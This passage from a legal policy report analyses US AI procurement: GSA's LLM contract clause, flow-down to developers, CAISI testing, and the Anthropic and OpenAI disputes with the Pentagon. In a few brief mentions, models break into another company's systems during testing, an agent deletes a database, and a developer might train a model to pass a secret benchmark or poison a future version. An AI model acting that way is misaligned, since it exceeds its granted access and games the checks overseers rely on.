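| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage of the contract's value |

The largest change is to the license. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) calls the June wording "much-improved" for suppliers. An agency that bought a model to summarize public comments could no longer claim that the license alone also gave it the right to use the model for surveillance. This protects developers against unexpected uses but does not require them to test or secure their models.

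The ban on refusals could have made the models less safe, as the Coalition warned. The March draft did not require changes to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A developer could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model, but might have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the same requests.

Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that remained in June, but Venable's account suggests that GSA dropped it. In March, the ban on refusals was part of the license right to enter data and receive outputs, and Venable's list of the June license rights omits that right. GSA could have moved the ban elsewhere in the clause, but Venable's evidence is more specific.

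The new right to fix a problem brought the clause closer to the executive order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this right and the liability cap among the draft's main protections for contractors. ACT (2026), a trade association, wanted GSA to define how long contractors would have to fix a problem. For a safety duty, the right amount of time depends on the failure. A developer might reasonably get thirty days to deliver a late test report, but an agency should not have to keep using a model for thirty days after its safeguards fail. A power to suspend use immediately would let the agency stop using the model while the supplier works on the problem.

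The March draft also let the parties to an individual order revise the license and the rules on changes to the model, including a duty to report weakened safeguards. This provision did not cover the paragraph on neutrality, so an agency could have negotiated away that duty more easily than the rule against "ideological dogmas".

### The clause in force since October 2026

The GSA clause is a deviation, not a final rule, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains despite its title. It is GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but has set no dates.

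The clause applies when the government buys a system in which an LLM is a "material feature", and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't apply to a contractor's internal office tools. This exclusion addresses one of the contractors' main complaints about the June draft. FedScoop notes that the clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. That could include products such as Microsoft's Copilot, although a supplier might still argue that the AI is incidental to the software the agency is buying.

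GSA gave way on several other points:

- Contractors must report a "material violation" within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. The June draft covered "any known non-adherence".
- Decommissioning costs after a termination for cause can't exceed 25 percent of the value of the affected order. In June the contracting officer would have chosen the percentage.
- The Unbiased AI Principles have mostly disappeared. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective when users ask for facts.

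It is unclear how the last change fits with Executive Order 14319, which told agencies to require compliance with both principles. An agency may decide it has to add its own neutrality term. The retreat also suggests that suppliers can bargain over a standard clause even when a president has ordered part of it, and they would probably resist expensive safety duties just as hard.

The government kept its power to act quickly and increased it in one respect. The June draft allowed an agency to suspend use of a model until the contractor resolved performance problems, while the clause in force lets it suspend use "at any time". The government may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities it chooses. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails.

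The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, except where the law or another mandatory clause provides otherwise. The Coalition had asked GSA to give the clause priority only for its terms on the security and confidentiality of government data. If GSA had agreed, a supplier's standard terms might have overridden the duty to report weakened guardrails, because that duty is not about data.

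### Where the flow-down breaks

The March draft included requirements for AI developers as well as contractors. It defined a "Service Provider" as a company that provides, operates or licenses an AI system "but is not a party to the contract", and listed things the service provider "must" do. A contract generally can't impose duties on a company that hasn't agreed to it. The draft therefore made the contractor responsible for the service provider's compliance, so the government could pursue the contractor for a developer's failure but had no claim against the developer.

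GSA took a more realistic approach in June. It defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and drafted a companion clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would have passed through the supply chain, including to companies outside the main contract. A developer would have had a short list of duties suited to what it controlled.

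The clause in force drops the role definitions and companion clauses. The contractor must now pass the clause's terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for this in the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is a sensible way to protect data, since a company that never sees an agency's files can't leak them, but it is less suited to AI safety because it leaves out the company that knows most about the model.

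Suppose an agency buys a document-review tool from a software firm. The tool sends each document to a model that a cloud company runs on its own servers, under license from the model's developer. The clause's duties can apply to the software firm and the cloud company because both handle government data. The developer never receives the documents, so it may have no duties. If the developer releases an update with weaker protection against cyber misuse, the software firm must report the change within seven days, but the clause doesn't require the developer to tell the software firm about it.

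In August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its schedule. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that AI companies had also been reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for FedRAMP accreditation, the government's security approval for cloud services. A developer could therefore have different duties for the same model depending on how an agency bought it.

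The flow-down can also fail when the developer does handle the data. Many integrators accept a developer's standard online terms by clicking a button and, as the Coalition complained, can't negotiate changes. It may be unclear whether a developer that supplies a model on these terms counts as a subcontractor, and the March draft said that service providers "may or may not be" subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that integrators may be responsible for meeting requirements even when they don't control the model.

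GSA already has detailed rules for click-through terms, but their purpose is to protect the government as a customer. Under the deviation text in Koses' memorandum, clicking "I agree" can't bind an agency to pay a supplier's legal costs. A supplier can't change the government's rights after the award without a signed modification. These rules remove unwanted terms from a license but don't add a right to test the model or learn about incidents. They also apply only to the terms on which an agency uses the product, so they don't help an integrator negotiate its own access.

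The Coalition proposed a safe harbor, under which a contractor would not be liable if it failed to comply because the developer refused to change its terms or disclose information. This would be fair to the contractor, but unless GSA also bound the developer, nobody would be responsible for meeting the requirement, and developers would have a reason to keep refusing.

GSA instead left the main contractor responsible for implementing the clause. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, which FedScoop treats as more demanding than the due diligence the June draft required. MeriTalk describes the duty as best efforts to conduct due diligence, and under that wording a contractor might comply by trying hard even if it learned little. According to Legal 500, a contractor can support its vetting with signed statements from subcontractors, FedRAMP documents or existing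 audits. These documents can show that a cloud service protects its customers' files, but an agency would need different evidence to know whether the model can plan a cyberattack.

It would be better for safety to divide the duties according to who can perform them. The company running the model would protect the data and report breaches. The developer would report weakened safeguards and provide test results, whether or not it saw any government data. GSA's June draft had the structure for this in its companion clause for developers. Mondaq notes that the clause in force still refers to the four roles and that GSA might still issue revised companion clauses.

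### How much of the clause concerns severe risks

A clause aimed at severe risks would cover at least testing before release, protection of the model's weights from theft, and reporting of dangerous incidents. GSA's clause partly covers pre-release testing and incident reporting, and its drafts contained little on protecting weights.

The government may test the model with its own benchmarks. The March draft specified that these tests would examine the system "as deployed and configured for government users" and required the contractor to provide the tools for running them. Such tests can show whether an agency's model gives dangerous answers in normal use, but not what it would do without its safeguards, which CAISI studies under its testing agreements. Because the agency is testing a product it has bought, the public may already have been using the same model for months.

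One provision of the March draft came closer to advance testing. A supplier planning to retire a model would have had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to the replacement for thirty days beforehand, or fifteen for a minor version. An agency could have used that time to look for new risks. But the period was tied to the old model's retirement, not the new model's public release, so a developer could have released the new model a year earlier without breaking the rule.

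The security terms mostly protect what the government puts into a model and gets out of it. Contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, restrict where it goes, and delete it when the contract ends. The March draft also required suppliers to treat any model customized for the government as confidential, which would include the customized weights. This protection did not cover the base model, which other customers use and which a hostile state would be more likely to want. The draft had no specific terms on protecting a commercial model's weights from theft.

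GSA narrowed the duty to report incidents as it revised the clause. The March draft used the definition in federal information security law, which covers threats to "information or an information system" and might have included a theft of model weights from a developer's servers. The clause in force covers incidents that affect an LLM used in the contract and that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A developer might not have to report a theft of weights if no government files were copied. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 under this wording either, since its models broke into another company's systems during internal testing.

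The seven-day notice about weakened guardrails is the duty that most directly concerns model safety. An agency that receives a notice can suspend the model or run new tests. But the duty does not forbid the change, and because the notice comes afterward, the agency may already have used the weaker version for a week. A contract could instead list required safeguards and forbid anyone to remove them without the agency's consent.

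The clause is more helpful for AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision. A system that works in steps must give the government a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail, which is similar to the step-by-step record that a tester of agents needs. MeriTalk notes that the requirement does not extend to explaining the model's internal reasoning. It also covers only the agency's own use, so it would help an agency find out why an agent deleted a database, but not what the same model did for a private customer.

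The remaining duties concern data, ownership, foreign control and accuracy. These are legitimate concerns for a buyer, and restrictions on foreign control may reduce the chance of tampering with a model. GSA never presented the clause as a frontier safety rule, and in June it changed the title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data" within them. The clause shows that standard terms can require notices, testing access and payment for removing a model, but an agency concerned about biological or cyber weapons would have to add most of the relevant duties itself.

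### CAISI testing and eligibility to sell

In March 2026 CAISI and GSA also agreed to work together, which could eventually link government testing to permission to sell to the government. CAISI has the testing expertise, and GSA controls the schedule through which agencies can order AI products. If GSA admitted only models CAISI had evaluated, a developer that now volunteers for testing would have to accept it to keep selling through the schedule.

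GSA's March draft does not mention CAISI, set a passing score, or require a model to undergo a government test before an agency can buy it. It provides testing rights only after the purchase. To make testing a condition of sale, GSA would have to put the evaluation in its solicitations, explain which models need one, and decide what happens when CAISI is too busy. CAISI's budget is too small for it to quickly evaluate every product that contains an LLM, but GSA could limit the requirement to frontier models and let resellers rely on the developer's evaluation, so that CAISI tests each model only once.

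The testing terms already in GSA's clause could support a weaker version. CAISI could supply safety benchmarks for agencies to run on the models they buy, and an agency could suspend any model that did badly. The March draft allowed the government to keep its benchmarks and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass a particular test, but it also makes a bad result harder to treat as a breach, because the contractor can say it was never told the standard. A contract could state the required result and the kinds of danger tested while keeping the individual questions secret.

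### State purchasing

OMB's memos do not bind state governments, which write their own purchasing rules. But federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's schedule, and the March draft defined "Government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA under the relevant statutes. A state that orders a model from the schedule might receive the same protections as a federal agency, if the final wording and the state's order preserve them.

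Under guidelines California issued in 2024, following an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom, bidders for state contracts must disclose whether their products include generative AI, and state agencies assess the risks before buying. The disclosure rule applies to ordinary software companies as well as AI developers. Officials can then ask for safety evidence or choose another product, but the rule itself does not require a company to test a model or fix problems found in testing.

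## Defense contracts: what they bind developers and the government to do

GSA has to write one clause for thousands of purchases, but the Pentagon can negotiate with each frontier developer separately, so it has more room to ask for safety tests or incident reports. However, most of what the public knows about these negotiations concerns how the military may use the models.

### Three routes into the military

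A developer's model can reach the military under an OT, under a FAR contract, or inside another company's platform. Anthropic's model, Claude, took at least two of these routes. Tillipman writes that in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype OT worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, where, according to the *Washington Post*, it proposed targets during the American campaign in Iran.

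The route affects what happens when one side thinks the other has broken the agreement. Under a FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure:

1. A contractor with a complaint submits a claim to the contracting officer, who issues a written decision. If the government has the complaint, the officer issues a decision against the contractor.
2. The contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year.
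3. In the meantime, the contractor normally has to keep working.

This procedure suits an agency that wants to enforce a safety duty, because its own officer decides first and the contractor has to appeal.

OTs fall outside the act because it covers contracts for buying goods and services, and Congress authorized OTs as transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Tillipman cites the Pentagon's guide to OTs on this point. OTs come with no default procedure, but the parties may copy the act's into their agreement or create their own.

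An other transaction (OT) agreement can still contain better safety terms than a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). A FAR dispute over whether a filter had failed might take years, while an OT could name an engineer to settle the question within two days. The Pentagon may also follow a successful prototype OT with a production agreement, without a new competition if it awarded the prototype OT competitively. The move to production is a good time to add testing and reporting duties, because the developer wants the larger deal and the military has learned how the model fails.

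Enforcement is hardest when the model is part of another company's platform. Tillipman explains that a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the platform company may govern how the military uses the model. Anthropic's usage limits applied partly through such agreements, which it had with the companies whose platforms carried Claude. If the military had broken a limit, Anthropic's contractual claim might have been against the platform company.

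| Route | Who owes a safety duty | How a dispute runs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct OT | The developer | By whatever procedure the parties chose | No standard terms fill the gaps |
| FAR contract | The developer or a reseller | Contracting officer, then a board or the Court of Federal Claims | Commercial purchases leave little room for special terms |
| Integrator's platform | The integrator, and the developer only through a flow-down | Under two separate contracts | The government may have no claim against the developer |

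### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down, mostly from facts that neither side contested. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

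Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means, so they depended on the military and its contractors honoring them. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into any contract to buy AI services. Tillipman reports that they had 180 days to do so, until 8 July.

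Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. These arguments were partly about what the model could safely do, but Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

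Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

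Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have stopped a defense contractor from buying Claude for its payroll office.

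The formal determinations followed on 3 March under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from the department's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and covers executive agencies more widely. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

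### Two lawsuits with opposite results

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the FASCSA determination in the D.C. Circuit appeals court and the other actions in the federal district court in northern California. Both suits contested the punishment, not a breach of contract, so neither court had to decide whether the military had kept to the usage limits or what Anthropic could collect if it had not.

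In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. Lin (2026) wrote that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching suppliers. Her final ruling of 27 August likewise allowed the Pentagon to choose its AI vendor but not to punish a vendor for criticizing it.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by penalizing the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The statute did not let him forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on its claims against several agencies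 that had taken no final action.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or disable a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would miss this.

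Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander might reasonably worry about a supplier's intentions even if the supplier cannot shut the system off. But the government could have dealt with that worry by simply no longer buying Claude, which both of Lin's rulings allowed.

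The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA determination while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the determination 2–1.

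The majority relied on a difference in wording between FASCSA and section 3252. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, while section 3252 refers to an adversary, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not change the model afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped FASCSA's required procedures before acting, but called the error harmless.

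Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too. The dissent has a point about the ordinary meaning of "sabotage". The majority answered that the statute was ambiguous and that courts should resolve such ambiguity in the government's favor in matters of national security.

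The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit had already described the refusal as the impetus in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints. The evidence partly supports both conclusions. Anthropic's refusal started the dispute, but Michael also complained in his memo justifying the designation that the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press.

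| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Determination upheld, 2–1 |

Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning directly affects safety commitments. According to Steptoe, the evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude with its ordinary safeguards. The court counted the refusals even though Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied. Herbert Smith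 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

That is true of any developer, so an agency could use the same reasoning against another company whose safeguards got in its way. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* says the company is concerned that businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

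On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

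At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had a permanent injunction against one designation and remained subject to the other. Mondaq notes that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The status of Anthropic's own agreements is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

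### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's designation, lists three red lines. Two are close to Anthropic's and prohibit using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The third prohibits using it for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system.

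The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than these red lines. It permits all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also cites the Pentagon's directive of 25 January 2023 on autonomous weapons, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate. A use that satisfied the directive could cross OpenAI's red line without breaking this part of the contract.

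OpenAI says the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Tillipman, in Washington Technology, finds limited support for this in the published text. The weapons directive is cited with a date, which suggests the parties meant that version. The published surveillance terms cite several laws without specifying whether later amendments apply. If the unpublished terms fix today's standards and the law is later loosened, the contract would restrict the government more than the law does.

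Contract limits that repeat existing law can still be useful. Tillipman points out that OpenAI generally could not sue to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat an illegal search as a breach of its own contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement.

On 2 March, after the public backlash, OpenAI announced a surveillance amendment providing that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment states that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data that the government buys. This closes an important gap, because agencies can buy location records from data brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it.

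Tillipman has two doubts about the new wording. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might mean that the ban applies only to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" also leaves unclear how the ban treats information about Americans collected as a by-product. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it returned profiles of forty Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had complied because the analyst did not intend to monitor them. A better clause would define domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or require officials to log and delete the profiles.

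OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two added clauses that OpenAI published mentions this restriction. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's muddled messaging that week had raised further questions about what it would do for the government. A written exclusion in the contract would be easier to rely on than OpenAI's account of an assurance.

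OpenAI's best argument for its agreement is that it runs the models on cloud servers, controls the filters and monitoring, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that this gives better protection than a usage policy alone, which it says other developers had relied on. The evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit supports the comparison, since Anthropic had clearer prohibitions but could not see whether the military obeyed them, while OpenAI says it can check. Tillipman notes the irony that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's constraints and then accepted an arrangement that seems to give OpenAI more control in practice.

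Restricting OpenAI's models to the cloud protects less against autonomous weapons than the company suggests. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. But a model on a server can choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. Maven was already using Claude to propose targets without running it on a weapon. Whether a person must approve each strike depends on how the military sets up the system, and a filter would have to detect from the requests it receives whether that approval is required.

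OpenAI's control may also last only while the Pentagon tolerates it. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. That would reduce the pressure on any one company only if its competitors accepted them.

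### What developers owe the Pentagon

The disputed clauses all limit the government, so the lawsuits and the OpenAI amendments are poor evidence on whether defense contracts can make a developer keep its own promises.

The testing provision in OpenAI's published terms limits the government, though it is easily mistaken for a duty on the developer. The terms refer to "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment. This restates the Pentagon's own directive, so the military has to make sure the testing happens. OpenAI might help, but nothing in the published text requires the company to test its model for dangerous capabilities or share the results.

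OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety controls is also a right rather than an obligation. The company could weaken a filter without breaking the contract, unless an unpublished clause forbids it.

The Anthropic case contains better evidence of checks on a developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company passed three kinds before the dispute:

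- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a clearance to support work classified up to Top Secret.
- In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified government workloads, under the government's cloud security program.
- Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation.

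The Pentagon's testing comes close to what supporters of safety contracts want. The buyer tests the model rather than the supplier, and an unapproved model stays out of operations. Because Claude Gov does not change after installation, Anthropic also can't replace the tested version with a weaker one. But the testing protects only the military, since Anthropic could release the same model to the public before the Pentagon had finished testing it or after the Pentagon had rejected it. The ruling describes the testing as a practice and does not identify a contract term that requires Anthropic to take part or to fix the problems testers find.

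A contract needs different terms when the developer hosts the model. The military only needs to test a fixed copy of Claude once after installing it, because that copy won't change. But OpenAI can update the filters at any time when it runs the system on its own cloud, so the Pentagon would need advance notice of changes, access to logs, and a right to repeat its tests. The Pentagon would also want a promise of continued service, because a developer that runs the servers can switch them off. Michael's fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation turned out not to fit Claude, but it is more realistic for a hosted model.

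Older defense rules already impose some duties. A company with a facility clearance signs a security agreement with the Defense Department that requires it to protect classified information and let officials inspect how it does so. A standard clause in many defense contracts requires contractors to report, within 72 hours, cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive defense information. An OT worth more than $5 million must normally include a clause allowing the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine the company's records.

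Several AI developers have sought classified work knowing that these rules came with it, which shows that they can accept inspections and deadlines. But the rules were written to protect the government's secrets and money, so the 72-hour rule might not apply if hackers stole a commercial model's weights from a server that held no defense information.

In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. Like an OMB memo, the section instructs the government, so developers have no obligations under it until the Pentagon puts the standards into its purchasing rules or a particular agreement. An OT would need its own term imposing the standards, because the defense supplement to the FAR does not automatically apply to OTs.

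If the standards cover the servers where a developer keeps its weights, they could fill a gap in GSA's clause. They could also benefit the public more than most purchasing rules do, because a developer generally has one set of weights for a given model, and protecting them for the Pentagon protects them for everyone. Security standards alone would not require tests for biological or cyber dangers, so the Pentagon would have to add that requirement separately.

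A contract that requires a developer's model to refuse certain requests would have to reconcile that duty with the January memo's preference for models without restrictive usage policies. It could do so by listing those requests, such as ones for help making a biological weapon, and naming the offices that may receive an exception. Researchers at a defense laboratory could then get answers that other users could not. The list would also protect the developer, since the Pentagon would struggle to call a refusal a supply chain risk after requiring it in writing.

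## Remedies for breach and the record of enforcement

An agency that discovers a supplier skipped a safety test has remedies ranging from withholding a payment to suing for fraud. Most work best for late deliveries and faulty goods, because the government can measure the loss. A skipped test may cause no measurable loss, so the most useful remedies are those that don't require proof of one.

### Remedies short of a fraud case

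The mildest remedy is to withhold payment. To do this, the agency has to show that the contractor failed to deliver something the contract made a condition of payment. A drafter can make this easy by listing the test report as a separate item with its own price. If testing appears only among the contractor's general promises, an agency that withholds a whole month's fee over a missing report may itself breach the contract. An agency that has already paid for a year's subscription has nothing to withhold until renewal.

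A cure notice is a formal warning that identifies a failure and gives the contractor time to fix it, normally at least ten days in federal purchasing. The agency needs evidence of the failure but not of any loss. Cure notices work well for a late report on a model that isn't yet in use, but badly for a test that should have come before release, because running the test late doesn't undo the months in which people used an untested model.

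The notice also has to describe the failure to the contractor. GSA's June draft would have required the government to disclose, under confidentiality protections, its basis for finding a breach of the draft's neutrality and truthfulness rules, according to Crowell & Moring. An agency that keeps its safety benchmarks secret would need a way to describe a failure without revealing the test questions.

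If the contractor doesn't fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default, known as termination for cause in commercial contracts. The agency must prove that the contractor failed to perform, and the contractor can argue that the cause was beyond its control. The agency doesn't have to show a financial loss, so this remedy suits a skipped test fairly well. The agency can also charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying a replacement. If a court later finds the default unjustified, it usually treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the government pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. A cautious contracting officer may terminate for convenience from the start, which removes the model but doesn't penalize the developer.

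Damages for a skipped test are slightly easier to calculate under a purchase contract than under a testing agreement. If the developer skips a test that an outside laboratory could run for $300,000, the agency can hire the laboratory and claim the $300,000 from the developer. The laboratory would need access from the developer, so the contract should require it. The claim would not cover harm to members of the public who used the same model, because they aren't parties to the contract.

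Suspension and debarment exclude a company from new contracts across the federal government. An agency can suspend a company temporarily on "adequate evidence" of serious misconduct, usually while an investigation continues. Debarment requires proof that the misconduct more likely than not occurred, and it generally lasts up to three years. The grounds include fraud and willful failure to perform a contract, so a company probably would not be excluded for forgetting one test but might be for deliberately skipping tests repeatedly.

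The rules allow agencies to exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish it. A developer that replaced the responsible managers and set up a proper testing program could argue that agencies can trust it again, and those changes would be good for safety. Even while a company is excluded, agencies can usually continue its existing contracts, and an agency head can make exceptions for compelling reasons.

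CFIUS can impose fines without proving a loss, but none of these remedies is a fine of that kind. The government's closest equivalent for contractors is the False Claims Act (FCA).

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act (FCA) in 1863 after suppliers cheated the government during the Civil War. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31* (2020), covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, causes someone else to submit one, or uses a false record to support one. A company that breaks the law owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments have more than doubled it.

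An FCA case starts with a claim, meaning a request for money "under a contract or otherwise", which covers OTs as well as FAR contracts. A bill that one company sends another also counts if the government provides the money and the work serves a government purpose, so the FCA can apply to a developer that has no contract with the government. If a developer gives a reseller a false safety certificate, and the reseller relies on it when billing an agency, the developer may have caused a false claim. This partly fills the gap left by weak flow-down clauses, although the developer must have made a false statement, not merely refused to make one. Misleading CAISI's testers would not normally be a false claim, because the testing agreements involve no federal payment.

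The leading case on what makes a claim false is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Massachusetts' Medicaid program, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her mother and stepfather learned that few of the clinic's staff were licensed to counsel patients or prescribe drugs without supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific kinds of therapy and job titles.

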